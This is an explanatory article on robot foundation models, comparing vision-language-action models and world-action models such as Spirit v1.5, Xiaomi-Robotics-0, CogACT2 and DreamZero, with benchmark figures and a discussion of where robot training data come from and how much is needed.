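| Model | Release in 2026 | Vision-language model | Targets per chunk | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
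| LingBot-VLA | January | Qwen2.5-VL | 50 | Learns to estimate depth |
| Spirit v1.5 | January | Qwen3-VL | 60 | Learns from unscripted demonstrations |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | February | Qwen3-VL | 30 | Moves while computing the next chunk |
| CogACT2 | November | RynnBrain1.1 | 30 | Learns movements from still images |

**Spirit v1.5.** Spirit AI's co-founder Han Fengtao told China Daily (2026) that combining perception, reasoning and action in one system reduces the errors of older modular designs. In a modular robot, one program might identify a cup, another plan a path and a third control the arm. If the first program passes on only the cup's position, the others cannot adjust for the fact that it is full. A VLA can use everything in the image until it outputs the movement. However, its failures are harder to diagnose because there is no intermediate plan for an engineer to inspect.

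The software in Spirit AI's *Spirit-v1.5* (2026) follows a standard design, with an action module of the same general type as Xiaomi's. The company attributes the model's strength mainly to the demonstrations it was trained on. According to Spirit AI's *RoboChallenge's Top-Ranked Embodied AI Model Goes Open Source* (2026), operators received a goal instead of a script, so the recordings include transitions between skills and the recoveries that teleoperated demonstrations often lack. Qiu Jiefan, an academic at Zhejiang University of Technology, told China Daily that the result was a significant step but that the technology was not ready for large-scale deployment.

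Xiaomi-Robotics-0 computes each new chunk of movement targets while the robot is still working through the old one. The simplest way to run a VLA is to stop the robot during this computation, but with Xiaomi's one-second chunks it would then pause about once a second, or more often if it used only a small part of each chunk. The computation takes 80 milliseconds. In that time the robot uses up two or three more of the old targets, so it skips the same number at the start of the new chunk.

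The arm can jerk when the robot switches between chunks, for example if the old chunk was taking it to the left of an obstacle and the new one takes it to the right. To prevent this, Xiaomi gives the action module the targets the robot is already committed to, and the module has to continue from those.

This allows a shortcut in training. One movement is usually similar to the next, so the network can achieve a low error by copying the committed targets and largely ignoring the cameras. Cai and colleagues saw this when a robot picked up several layers of a towel at once. Shaking the towel could not flatten it, but the robot kept shaking it instead of letting go and taking a new grip. Their solution is to let only the first few new movements use the committed targets, so that later ones have to rely on the images and the instruction.

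With this change the robot folded 1.2 towels a minute, compared with about 1.0 for a version that stopped to compute and for π0.5. It was also the fastest at taking Lego structures apart and sorting the bricks by colour, but the two models that stopped to compute sorted slightly more bricks correctly. The robots that kept moving reacted more slowly, gripped less precisely and sometimes sent bricks flying. Xiaomi had recorded 400 hours of towel folding and 338 hours of Lego work for these two tasks.

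Cai and colleagues also found that training a vision-language model to control a robot can destroy the abilities it already had. A version they trained only on robot data scored zero on all ten tests of general image understanding that they reported. They avoided most of the loss by mixing ordinary image-and-text examples into the training. The final model scored 84.4 on one of those tests, compared with 88.7 for the Qwen model it started from.

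Microsoft Research Asia and several Chinese universities built **CogACT2** to test how well a small, simple VLA could perform with better training data. It has 2.4 billion parameters, about half as many as Xiaomi's model, and produces a chunk in 93 milliseconds. At each step, the action module outputs an estimate of the finished chunk, equivalent to *m* in the table above, instead of the velocity.

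Its most original feature is ImageAct, a program that makes training examples from ordinary photographs. It estimates the distance to the objects in a photograph, draws a virtual robot into the scene, and calculates how the gripper would have to move to touch a particular cup, push it or approach it from the left. No robot performs the movement, so the examples contain no information about weight, friction or slipping. But they do cover objects and rooms that don't appear in any recordings of robots, and the same picture can be used with many different instructions.

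After post-training on 726 demonstrations, CogACT2 unscrewed a bottle cap with two five-fingered hands in 53 per cent of attempts. The same network without the earlier broad training never succeeded, and neither did π0.5. Gao Yang had listed this task among those Spirit AI's robots did not yet do well.

### Where VLAs break down

A robot that keeps moving while it computes still acts on old images. A hand moving at half a metre a second travels four centimetres in the 80 milliseconds Xiaomi's model takes to compute. If the robot runs a whole chunk before using the next one, its last movement depends on an image that is about a second old. A 60-target chunk like Spirit v1.5's would last two seconds at the same rate. Engineers can replace chunks sooner, but this requires more computing and creates more joins between movements. The delay hardly matters when the robot is folding a towel on a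 quiet table, but it matters much more if a person reaches across.

Errors accumulate when a task has several stages. In tests by CogACT2's developers, an AgiBot robot had to pick up an object with one hand, pass it to the other and put it down. With familiar objects, it completed the three stages in 100, 93.3 and 96.4 per cent of the attempts that reached them, for an overall success rate of 90 per cent. With unfamiliar objects and tablecloths, the rates were 86.7, 61.5 and 87.5 per cent, and the overall rate fell to 46.7 per cent.

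LingBot-VLA 2.0 often completed most of a task and then failed at the last precise placement or release. On the AgileX robot it made 60 per cent progress at packing tools and 57 per cent at sorting blocks, but never completed either task. Wu and colleagues also had a robot put objects into a refrigerator, a task with 11 steps. The robot succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts under familiar conditions. When they moved its starting position by up to 10 centimetres and swapped some of the food for kinds it had not been trained on, the rate dropped to 13 per cent (two of 15 attempts).

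LingBot-VLA's first version and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 have weak memory because they use only the current images. If a recipe calls for two spoonfuls of rice, the table may look almost the same before and after the first, and the model then cannot tell whether to scoop again. OpenDriveLab's *Open-sourcing GO-1*, about a VLA from a research group that works with AgiBot, reports that the model could not track its progress when the camera views at different stages of a task were identical.

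CogACT2 adds one image from a second earlier. This can show which way something is moving, but not which drawer the robot searched a minute ago. Adding many more images would help, but it would require more computing and increase the delay. In July, Spirit AI demonstrated a successor, Spirit v1.6, on a long, multi-step job, according to Gasgoo. Such a demonstration shows that the robot can complete the sequence, but not how often it succeeds.

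A VLA can also perform the wrong task competently because it has not learned to use the instruction. If every training scene with a spoon and a bowl of rice comes with the instruction to scoop the rice, the model can predict the movement from the picture alone, and training does little to make it use the words. The robot may then start scooping when someone asks it to move the bowl.

Liang and colleagues tested whether models ignore the words of an instruction by changing the instruction while leaving the objects in a simulated scene where they were. LingBot-VLA's success rate was 87.6 per cent on the standard version of the simulation. It fell to 31.6 per cent on the new instructions, and was only 5 per cent when the instruction specified where to place one object relative to another. CogACT2's success rate fell from 95.3 to 61.2 per cent. Some of the new instructions also called for unfamiliar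 objects or actions, so the drop is not entirely due to the models ignoring words.

ImageAct partly remedies this, because in its examples only the instruction determines which of several movements is right. In a smaller training run, it raised success on the new instructions from 51.7 to 55.2 per cent. CogACT2 also computes each movement with and without the instruction, then exaggerates the difference. This added one percentage point on the same test, and more than three in scenes with unfamiliar backgrounds, clutter and lighting. Even with both techniques, CogACT2 stacked objects in the requested order in only about one attempt in nine.

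## How world models let a robot predict before it acts

A VLA goes straight from the present scene to a movement, without having to predict what the movement will do. The second main design for robot brains adds that prediction. Given the present scene and an action, a world model predicts what will happen next, often as video. A world-action model (WAM) learns to predict future scenes and the robot's actions together.

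### What each model estimates

Each design estimates a different conditional probability:

- VLA: *p*(*a* | *o*, *l*)
- World model: *p*(*v* | *o*, *a*)
- World-action model: *p*(*v*, *a* | *o*, *l*)

As before, *o* is the observation and *l* is the instruction. *a* is a chunk of movements, and *v* is the video of what happens next. The bar means "given". A VLA estimates which movements are likely given the scene and the instruction, while a world model estimates which futures are likely given the scene and a movement.

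Suppose somebody asks the robot to push aside a cup whose centre is six centimetres from the edge of a table. In the training demonstrations, the cups stood in the middle of the table and people pushed them ten centimetres. A VLA may push this cup ten centimetres too, even if that takes it over the edge, because its training never required it to predict a fall.

A planning program can use a world model to predict the results of several pushes before choosing one. The model predicts that pushing the cup ten centimetres towards the edge will make it fall to the floor, and that pushing it ten centimetres along the edge will leave it standing, so the program picks the second push. But the program needs a way to score the predicted videos, and it has to run the world model several times before the robot moves.

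A WAM avoids this search. Its probability splits into two factors:

*p*(*v*, *a* | *o*, *l*) = *p*(*v* | *o*, *l*) · *p*(*a* | *o*, *l*, *v*)

The first factor, video prediction, is how the scene will change as the robot carries out the instruction. The second, inverse dynamics, is the movement that would produce the predicted video. For the cup, the model might predict a video of it sliding along the edge and output the push that would make it slide that way. Some WAMs finish the video before computing the movement, and others compute both at the same time. Neither kind normally compares the predicted future with alternatives or checks that it is safe.

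### DreamZero and the case for prediction

The first factor contains no robot movements, so a developer can train it on video without action labels. A clip of a person pushing a cup shows how cups slide and fall, even though it records no joint angles. Developers hope that these physical patterns will carry over to tasks the robot has never practised.

Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, tested both ideas at the American chipmaker Nvidia. Their model, DreamZero, started as a video generator with 14 billion parameters. They trained it on about 500 hours of teleoperation with AgiBot's G1, a two-armed mobile robot, in 22 places that included homes, shops and offices. They then tested it in new places with new objects, where it made 80 attempts at familiar tasks and 80 at tasks absent from the training data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces.

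DreamZero averaged 62.2 per cent progress on the familiar tasks and 39.5 per cent on the new ones. The best VLA in the comparison averaged 27.4 and 16.3 per cent, although it had trained on thousands of hours of robot data before receiving the same 500 hours. VLAs without that earlier training scored close to zero.

On a second robot, a single Franka arm, DreamZero made 49 per cent progress on new tasks but completed only 9 of 40 attempts. Nvidia's own VLA, GR00T N1.6, completed five and π0.5 three. DreamZero's advantage also shrank after 12 to 40 hours of demonstrations for each of three jobs. It was then about as good as the VLAs at folding shirts and clearing tables, and clearly better only at packing fruit.

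To test learning from video alone, Ye and colleagues added 12 minutes of video of people performing nine of the new tasks, without action labels. DreamZero's progress on those tasks rose from 38.3 to 54.3 per cent. With 20 minutes of video from a different robot instead, it rose to 55.4 per cent. Both gains are only slightly larger than their combined standard errors, so chance may account for part of them.

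### Delay and wrong predictions

A second of video contains far more numbers than a second of arm movements, so predicting it takes much more computing. On one graphics processor, the basic version of DreamZero needed 5.7 seconds to compute a 1.6-second chunk, so the robot would have stood still most of the time.

Ye and colleagues cut the delay to about 150 milliseconds, but they used two of Nvidia's GB200 data-centre processors. They reduced the delay partly by using fewer flow-matching steps. Going from four steps to one lowered progress at clearing a table from 83 to 52 per cent, because the video was still too noisy to guide the movement well. Extra training on pairs of noisy video and clean movements raised it to 74 per cent.

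Predicted video can also look right but be physically wrong. Friction and weight are hard to see, so a model may show the cup stopping safely on a tabletop that is wet. Most of DreamZero's failures happened because the predicted video was wrong and the robot carried out the matching movement. After each chunk, the software replaces the predicted images with real ones, which stops errors from building up, but by then the cup may already have fallen. Shrinking the network to save computing makes the problem worse. In a shorter training run, a version with 5 billion parameters made more visual errors and reached 21 per cent progress on easy tasks, against 50 per cent for the full-sized one.

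### Does the robot need to predict while it acts?

If video prediction helps mainly by teaching the network about the world, a robot could learn it in training and skip it while working. Yuan, Dong and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the robot maker Galaxea tested this idea in *Fast-WAM* (2026). They trained four versions of a 6-billion-parameter network. Two predicted video while the robot worked. A third, Fast-WAM, learned to predict video in training but computed only movements while the robot worked. The fourth never learned to predict video.

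On RoboTwin, a simulation with more than 50 two-armed tasks, Fast-WAM succeeded in 91.8 per cent of attempts. The two versions that also predicted video while acting reached 90.6 and 91.3 per cent, and the version without video training reached 83.8 per cent. The team also recorded 60 hours of towel folding on a real Galaxea robot. On that task, the three versions with video training performed similarly, while the version without it succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts. Fast-WAM needed 190 milliseconds per chunk of actions, and the slowest version needed 810. Yuan and colleagues concluded that video prediction may help mainly during training.

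But their tests closely resembled the training data. Later studies repeated the comparison under less familiar conditions and got a different answer. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni et al., 2026) used the same network design on LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks, and on LIBERO-Plus, which changes details such as camera position, lighting and wording. *iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark et al., 2026) trained both kinds of model on DROID, a large, varied collection of real robot recordings, and tested them on a real arm in new surroundings.

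| Test | Success with predicted future at work | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, RoboTwin (Yuan and colleagues) | 90.6% and 91.3% | 91.8% |
| Familiar tasks, LIBERO (Zhou and colleagues) | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Changed scenes, LIBERO-Plus (Zhou and colleagues) | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| Ten demonstrations per task, LIBERO (Zhou and colleagues) | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| New tasks after video without action labels, LIBERO (Zhou and colleagues) | 69.9% | 5.9% |
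| Real robot in new surroundings (Kapoor and colleagues) | 80.0% | 13.3% |

Zhou and colleagues found the largest gap between the two models when both were given unlabelled video of new tasks, the kind of data that makes WAMs attractive. Without this video, both models succeeded in less than 7 per cent of attempts. With it, only the model that used a predicted future improved much. A likely reason is that the video showed the network what the new tasks look like, but the part that produces movements had been trained only on other tasks, so it needed the predicted future to produce the right movements.

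Kapoor and colleagues saw something similar on the real robot. Their version of Fast-WAM sometimes handled the wrong object, or gave up on the right one after a missed grasp. The underlying video generator could predict plausible futures for the same scenes, so the network contained the relevant knowledge but made little use of it when generating movements.

In *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, a Samsung study, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that giving the movement part access to the predicted future raised success on LIBERO-Plus by 15 to 16 percentage points, but lowered it by 2 to 4 points on familiar tasks with a simulated humanoid. Adding noise to the predicted scenes barely affected the robot, while swapping their order cut success under changed conditions by 24 to 32 points. The robot apparently needs an accurate picture of objects such as a cup much less than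 it needs the order of events, such as the hand arriving before the cup moves.

This suggests a robot doesn't need the finished video. Zhou and colleagues stopped the video computation after the first of ten steps, when the images were still pure noise, and kept almost all the benefit. They trained their own model, Simple-WAM, for this single step. It scored 79.5 per cent on LIBERO-Plus and ran 3.8 times as fast as the version that predicted full video.

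But a single step doesn't always work. A scene can lead to many futures, and in flow matching the random starting noise determines which one the model produces. The model might generate a video of the cup moving left when it moved right in the recorded demonstration, and the network learns little from such mismatches. When Kapoor and colleagues trained a one-step model this way on the varied DROID recordings, it succeeded in less than 3 per cent of simulated attempts, although the same method had worked well with LIBERO's more uniform demonstrations.

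During training, iWAM runs the flow backwards to find the noise that corresponds to each recorded future. The network then learns the movement from a single step starting from that noise. In use, the robot starts from random noise and takes only this one step. iWAM succeeded in 51 of 60 attempts on the real arm, three more than the model that predicted full video, with about a sixth of the delay.

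For familiar tasks, predicting video only during training seems to be enough. In new surroundings, the robot does much better with some information about the future while it acts, even if it never generates a watchable video.

### A Chinese WAM built for speed

The Chinese company GigaAI chose the same side of this trade-off as Fast-WAM. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.5* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with one part for video and a smaller part for movement. In training, the video part predicts what the scene will look like after a given movement, but the movement part has no access to that prediction. When the robot is working, the software skips the future video.

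GigaWorld-Policy-0.5 computes a chunk in 85 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, compared with 110 for π0.5, the VLA, and 182 for Fast-WAM. Its lead over π0.5 comes from a faster software runtime written specially for it, without which it also takes 110 milliseconds. Similar engineering could probably speed up other models too.

On a real robot arm, it completed 16 of 20 attempts at two long tasks, heating food and arranging tableware. The best of the other models, which included π0.5 and Fast-WAM, completed 12. The sample is small, and GigaAI post-trained the model on the same robot it used for testing. The results therefore don't indicate how well the model would perform in an unfamiliar kitchen, where the other studies found that leaving out future prediction hurts most.

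### Skills for VLAs, shops and homes for WAMs?

Tang Jian, chief technology officer of the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, told Yicai Global that VLAs can train robots in specialised skills for particular settings. He said WAMs suit more open environments, such as shops and homes, where a robot has to generalise more. VLAs remain more common in China and generally need less computing.

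ACE Robotics, a spin-off of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, has bet on world models, but its chairman, Wang Xiaogang, told Chen that the industry's most critical challenge was to connect hardware, data, models and real workplaces so that each round of use improves the next. AgiBot's Yao Maoqing said that a shortage of data about the physical world was holding back the training of world models. Online video is plentiful, but it doesn't record forces or a robot's joint positions.

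The first half of Tang's division fits the evidence fairly well. VLAs matched DreamZero on two of three tasks with many demonstrations, and a pretrained π0.5 folded towels better and faster than any version of Fast-WAM. For a robot that repeats a few known tasks, predicting the future while it works adds delay and may not improve the results.

The second half is less certain. DreamZero and the DROID experiments support it. In simulated new surroundings, π0.5 succeeded in 65.0 per cent of attempts and the full video-predicting model in 96.7 per cent. But CogACT2, the small VLA from Liang and colleagues, scored 94.6 per cent on LIBERO-Plus without predicting any future scenes, well above Simple-WAM's 79.5. CogACT2 had first trained on about 9,800 hours of robot demonstrations, so this isn't a fair comparison of the designs, but it does show that broad training can make a VLA robust to many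 of the same changes.

*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports a similar result on RoboDojo, a newer simulated test. Its VLA came sixth of 35 models by success rate, ahead of every entry labelled as a WAM, but succeeded in only 7.6 per cent of attempts. An earlier comparison that Tang and colleagues cite found WAMs generally more robust to visual noise, changes in lighting and rearranged objects, but still vulnerable to geometric changes, which a robot would often meet when moving around a shop or home. On present evidence, WAMs have an advantage in learning new tasks from little robot data, but neither design is reliable enough for open settings.

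The two designs are also merging. When controlling a robot, Fast-WAM and GigaWorld-Policy-0.5 compute *p*(*a* | *o*, *l*), just as a VLA does, while LingBot-VLA 2.0 adds some prediction to a VLA's training. Tang and colleagues trained one network on a VLA's usual objective plus video prediction, inverse dynamics and the prediction of scenes from movements. The extra objectives generally lowered success on familiar tasks, whereas video training had raised it for Yuan and colleagues, who used a different network. The benefit of learning to predict therefore seems to depend on the rest of the model.

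VLAs and WAMs still differ in two ways. Most VLAs start from a network trained on still images and text, while most WAMs start from one trained on video. The second difference applies only to some WAMs, such as DreamZero, Simple-WAM and iWAM, which still use a predicted future when the robot acts.

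## Where training data come from and what more of it buys

VLAs and world-action models both learn from recordings of physical work, and very few such recordings existed when firms began to need them. Chatbot companies can start with decades of writing on the internet, but nobody had much reason to record how a robot's joints moved while it cleared a table. Robot firms therefore have to make most of their data themselves. They get it from teleoperated robots, people wearing sensors, ordinary video of people, simulators and robots already at work. The cheaper methods generally provide less of the information a robot needs.

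### Teleoperated robots

A recording of a teleoperated robot pairs camera images with joint movements from the kind of machine that will later do the job. A robot with suitable sensors can also record how hard its fingers pressed and whether an object slipped. Data about touch, force and slipping have to come from real robots, according to Xinhua.

Teleoperated recording is expensive because each hour ties up a robot as well as a person, and somebody has to reset the objects after every attempt. At a Beijing AI conference covered in Gasgoo's *The Second Half of Embodied AI* (2026), Xu Huazhe, who founded Poke Robotics and teaches at Tsinghua University, said that firms cannot build enough robots to equip large teams of collectors, that each robot costs a lot, and that the equipment is awkward to move into people's homes. As a result, most teleoperated recordings come from a narrow range of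 rooms and tasks.

Operators also work slowly. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a VLA that Alibaba's Qwen Team trained on robot recordings and human video. The team had to slow the human recordings to between 25 and 60 per cent of their original speed to match the robots. An hour of teleoperation therefore contains much less handling than an hour of the same work done by hand.

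Teleoperation can still produce a useful amount of data, such as the 20,000 hours that Wu and colleagues used for the first LingBot-VLA.

### People wearing sensors

Spirit AI makes up for the shortage of robots by recording people. It employs about 1,000 contractors across China to wear data-collection equipment at home or in factories. When Reuters visited the company's Beijing offices in September 2026, dozens of young people wearing sensors were repeating movements in its data training centre. They opened fridges, unlocked safes and cut vegetables, AsiaOne reported. A robot was also chopping vegetables there while an employee watched.

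Spirit AI (2026) says data from its wearable devices cost 90 per cent less than data from teleoperation. It did not give a price per hour, but at that ratio the budget for 100,000 hours of teleoperation would pay for a million hours of data from people wearing the devices.

The sensors record where a person's hands went, but not which joint angles would take a robot's hand to the same place or whether its motors could hold the weight. Xiaomi reduces this mismatch by giving its collectors handheld grippers with jaws like a robot's. The collectors use the grippers as hands while cameras record the scene. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes more than 100,000 hours of such recordings from homes, shops, factories, offices and outdoor spaces.

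Each recording also needs a written description, or the model cannot connect movements with instructions. Writing these by hand would take too long at this scale. Xiaomi's software cut the recordings into clips of equal length, and a vision-language model described what changed in each one, such as a gripper lifting a shoe off the floor. Processing the whole collection took about two weeks.

Xiaomi still used some expensive data. After training the model on the cheap hours, it added about 10,000 hours of post-training data, including more than 7,200 hours from its own robots. This taught the model to control real arms and to respond to instructions such as "put the shoe away" instead of descriptions of what changed.

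### Ordinary video of people

Ordinary video is the cheapest source of training data. A world-action model can learn from it directly, but a VLA needs robot movements to copy, and many robots have two-jaw grippers that can't directly reproduce the movements of a five-fingered human hand.

The Qwen Team therefore converts first-person video into imitation robot data. It starts with footage for which software or sensors have already estimated the position of every finger joint. The thumb becomes one jaw of the gripper. The other jaw is a virtual fingertip, *f*, which blends the tips of the index and middle fingers:

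*f* = 0.7 · *index* + 0.3 · *middle*

The centre of the gripper, *p*, lies halfway between the thumb tip, *t*, and this virtual fingertip. The opening of the jaws, *w*, is the distance between them:

*p* = ½(*t* + *f*)  and  *w* = ‖*t* − *f*‖

If somebody holds a cup with the thumb seven centimetres from the virtual fingertip, the imitation gripper opens seven centimetres.

The software then erases the person's arms from the video and fills in the background behind them. It searches for the base position from which the robot's arm could reach the most hand positions, and calculates the joint angles. Finally, it draws the robot into the scene, hiding any part that would be behind a nearer object.

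The team repeated this for 15 different pairs of robot arms, turning 1,933 hours of human video into 24,808 hours of robot data, about two-thirds of its 38,100-hour collection. But the robot data repeat the same human behaviour about 13 times. The copies teach the model how different arms look and move, but add no new kitchens or tasks. A firm's total hours can therefore make its data look more varied than they are.

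American research suggests that video of people can help train robots. Nvidia's *Gr00t-N1.5* (2025) introduced a humanoid robot brain that at first succeeded with unfamiliar objects in 15 per cent of attempts. Nvidia says this rose to 55 per cent after further training that included video of people handling those objects, though by then the objects were no longer really unfamiliar.

### Simulated or real?

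Simulation costs little per hour once somebody has built the scene, and it works very well for training backflips. Firms disagree about how well it can teach robots to handle objects.

Galbot, a Beijing humanoid maker, relies heavily on simulated data. It used about a billion simulated images to train GraspVLA (2025), a model for picking things up. Simulators suit this task because most of the objects are rigid, and a program can produce many combinations of shapes, tables and lighting. Even firms that use mostly real recordings add some simulated data. One simulated dataset supplies over 3,600 of the roughly 11,400 hours of robot recordings in the Qwen Team's collection.

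Spirit AI relies overwhelmingly on real data. Gao Yang told Reuters that simulators handle rigid bodies well but still have trouble with flexible objects such as electric cables. This is partly because a cable can bend anywhere along its length. Six numbers describe a rigid cup's position and orientation, but a simulator has to divide a cable into many short pieces and calculate how each one pulls on the next. Small errors in stiffness or friction add up along the cable, so the simulated end may be far from the real one. This matters to Spirit AI because its robots handle wire harnesses at the battery maker CATL.

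Warehouses have similar problems. Liu Lige, who is in charge of warehouse robots at JD Logistics, told an AI conference in Shanghai that laboratory recordings mostly use parcels of standard shapes, while robots in real warehouses handle reflective packaging, soft bags and tangled tape (Gasgoo, *Embodied AI Faces More Than Just a Data Shortage*, 2026). Bags and tape bend and stick in ways that are hard to simulate, and reflections interfere with cameras.

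JD invests in Spirit AI and uses its robots, but JD's own researchers still use simulation extensively. *JoyAI-Sim* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts with video of people and uses the simulator mainly as a filter. The software rebuilds the scene from the video and makes a simulated robot attempt the person's movements. It then checks whether the robot can reach the object, hits anything or makes proper contact with its grip. Movements that pass become training data, with new images generated from the robot's point of view. The Qwen Team's conversion mainly checks whether the arm can reach, so JD's method should catch more impossible movements.

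Liu and colleagues run their final tests on real robots rather than rely on simulation alone. They warn that a simulated success rate can change because the physics is inaccurate, the starting position is fragile or the success check uses the wrong definition. A movement that works in simulation may also be awkward, so they transfer simulated robot movements to a simulated human hand to let people judge whether the motion looks natural.

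Gao's objection is strong for cables, bags and cloth, but much weaker for cups and boxes. JD's approach also shows that a firm can take the behaviour from video of people and use the simulator only to adapt it to a robot. This still cannot supply the forces missing from the video.

### Robots already at work

A robot working in a warehouse records data on the right machine handling the right objects, including its mistakes. Fifty robots working 20 hours a day for 300 days would produce 300,000 hours of data a year as a by-product. But most of those hours would show a few movements repeated thousands of times, and a firm can collect them only after its robots are good enough for somebody to use.

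The failures are probably the most valuable part of the data. In one approach, a person takes over when the robot goes wrong and steers it back. Liu and colleagues, discussing an American model that learned this way, point out that the corrections cover the kinds of errors the robot makes in practice, which ordinary demonstrations rarely cover. JD can also recreate a failure in its simulator and use it to generate more examples of recovery.

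Reinforcement learning can use failures without a correction. Typically, a second network learns from past attempts to estimate the chance of success, *V*, at each moment. The program then scores a movement by how much it changed this estimate:

*A* = *V*(after) − *V*(before)

Suppose a robot has an 80 per cent chance of getting a cup into the sink. It grips the cup by the wet rim, and the chance drops to 30 per cent. The movement scores −0.5, so training makes it less likely. Without such an estimate, training could use only the final outcome, a broken cup, and might also discourage the good movements that came earlier.

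Chinese firms often advertise this loop from work to training and back, but Gasgoo reports that at many of them it remains largely an idea. Wu Wei, chief executive of Manifold AI, said that self-driving car companies have elaborate systems for checking and labelling what their vehicles record, while robot firms concentrate on collecting data and lack most of the later stages. Until robot firms build those stages, putting more robots to work will mainly produce recordings that go unused.

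### Clean data or "dirty data"

Firms also disagree about how tidy a demonstration should be. AsiaOne reported that some other Chinese training centres have people repeat a movement 50 or more times before one recording is precise enough to count as "clean". Consistent examples are easier to learn from, since a model trained on ten people picking up a cup in ten ways must also learn which differences matter. But if only one recording in 50 is good enough, most of the operators' time produces no usable data, and the model gets no examples of recovering from a bad grip.

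Spirit AI argues for training on "dirty data", its term for unscripted demonstrations like those it used for Spirit v1.5. To test this, the company trained one model on scripted demonstrations and another on the same amount of unscripted data, then trained both further on new tasks. The model trained on unscripted data learned the new tasks faster and had a lower validation error, which is the average difference between its predicted movements and those in recordings it had not trained on.

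The experiment supports Spirit AI's argument, but the company's announcement does not give the size of either difference, and a lower validation error does not guarantee that a robot succeeds more often.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) used AgiBot's public collection of more than a million demonstrations in a competitor's study, *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* They trained models on three sets, each a tenth of the collection, and then trained each model further on the same four test tasks: wiping a table, folding shorts, pouring water and making a sandwich. Every model made ten attempts at each task in familiar conditions, with new objects or surroundings, and with visual distractions. The scores gave partial credit, with 1 for perfect completion.

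| Training set | Average score |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the settings | 0.33 |
| The tenth of tasks most relevant to the tests | 0.36 |
| A tenth of the demonstrations of every task | 0.46 |

The most varied training set produced the best results, even though it contained fewer examples of the tested skills. Variety of settings mattered most when conditions changed. These results are good evidence for the part of Spirit AI's argument about what people do and where they do it.

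Shi and colleagues also found that differences in operators' speed make training data less useful. Two operators may move a cup along the same path, one of them twice as fast. A model trained to predict the next second of movement then has two different targets for the same situation, although the difference is only habit. They trained a small network to estimate the usual speed for each scene and adjusted the recordings towards it, while keeping the differences in route. This raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, as much as they gained from 2.5 times the training data. The score for pouring water, where timing matters a lot, rose from 0.20 to 0.32.

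AgiBot used skilled operators and checked their recordings carefully, so its varied data were already fairly clean, and the study does not test sloppy demonstrations. It suggests that firms should vary tasks and settings while keeping movements reasonably consistent. Buyers seem to want the same combination. A 2026 list of wanted datasets from Beijing's bureau of economy and information technology includes teleoperated recordings with consistent, fast and accurate movements in varied surroundings.

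### Why recordings from different robots don't mix

One way to get more training data is to pool data from different robot brands. XYZ Embodied AI, a Chinese company, combined more than 200,000 pieces of data from over 20 brands, but its chief executive, Liu Dong, told the Shanghai conference that the result was an unusable "mess". The company had to build a platform to convert all the camera views and joint information into one format before it could train on the data.

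The same number can mean different things in different datasets. Turning a joint by +30 degrees may move one robot's hand inwards and another's outwards. Some datasets measure the hand's position from the robot's base and others from its shoulder. The Qwen Team even found different conventions for the same model of robot. Liu said two robots of the same model can also differ physically if they come from different production batches.

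Some recordings are faulty. A robot should move at the same time as its command or slightly later, so if it seems to move first, the clocks were probably out of step. The Qwen Team checked every dataset for this mismatch and threw out 81 per cent of the episodes in one group of recordings.

To make the rest compatible, the team used one list of 80 numbers for every robot, similar to the list of 55 in LingBot-VLA 2.0. The team also described hand movements relative to the camera, so "three centimetres to the right in the image" means the same for every robot, whatever the shape of its arm.

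The team tested this with about 6,000 demonstrations on one type of robot and 130 on another, made by ARX. The ARX robot then tried four tasks that nobody had demonstrated on it, such as stacking plates, ten times each. It succeeded in 55 per cent of the 40 attempts. Without the shared camera-based movements the rate was 12.5 per cent, and without the fixed list it was 7.5 per cent. The exact rates are uncertain with so few attempts, but the gap is too large to be chance.

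AgiBot's data offer a way to avoid the problem. Shi and colleagues compared a model trained only on AgiBot's G1 with one trained on a public collection from 22 kinds of robot. After 100 demonstrations per task on a third company's robot, the AgiBot-trained model scored 0.43 and the other 0.38. The difference is within the margin of error, so the result is best treated as a tie. That is still useful to a company with many robots of one type, such as AgiBot, because it can skip the work of combining formats. Several of the study's authors work at AgiBot.

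### How many hours would be enough?

Yao Maoqing of AgiBot, one of those authors, estimates that robots need 100 million hours of data to succeed in 70 to 80 per cent of attempts at common tasks without extra training. Language models, by his calculation, are trained on text equivalent to about 10 billion hours of speech. He puts all robot data at less than a ten-thousandth of that, or under a million hours. This roughly agrees with an industry figure, reported by Gasgoo, of 500,000 hours of good real-world data worldwide in early 2026.

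Gao Jiyang, chief executive of the robot maker Galaxea, makes a similar comparison with language models and arrives at 1 to 10 million hours. He notes that a person spends only about 100,000 waking hours in the physical world by the age of 18. The two executives' estimates differ by a factor of ten to a hundred even though they start from the same analogy, which shows how little anyone knows about the right number.

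The table shows how long 1,000 contractors would need to record various amounts of data. It assumes that each records six usable hours a day for 300 days a year, a combined 1.8 million hours a year.

| Amount of data | Hours | Time for 1,000 contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Most Chinese models | under 100,000 | under 17 working days |
| Spirit AI's target for the end of 2026 | over 1 million | at least 167 working days |
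| Gao Jiyang's estimate | 1 to 10 million | 7 months to 5.6 years |
| Yao Maoqing's estimate | 100 million | 56 years |

The figure for most Chinese models comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, which Xinhua cited in November. That figure differs from Yao's estimate by a factor of at least a thousand.

The estimate in the first row seems too optimistic. If 1,000 people could record 100,000 usable hours in under a month, most firms would have passed that mark long ago. Spirit AI had over 200,000 hours in February 2026 by its own count, while Gasgoo put the company's real-world data at just over 100,000 hours in the first quarter. The two figures may count different things, but both suggest that the workforce was new or that each person produced far less than six usable hours a day. To go from 200,000 hours in February to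 a million by December, 1,000 contractors would each have to average about 3.2 usable hours a day over 250 working days.

The industry as a whole could reach Yao's figure, since about 56,000 people could record 100 million hours in a year. At an assumed 40 yuan (about six dollars) an hour, their wages would total about 4 billion yuan, nearly as much as Spirit AI has raised in total. Equipment and checking would add to that. Firms that want data on this scale are recording people because teleoperation at the same pace would also need 56,000 robots, and makers worldwide shipped only about 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026.

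### What more data has bought

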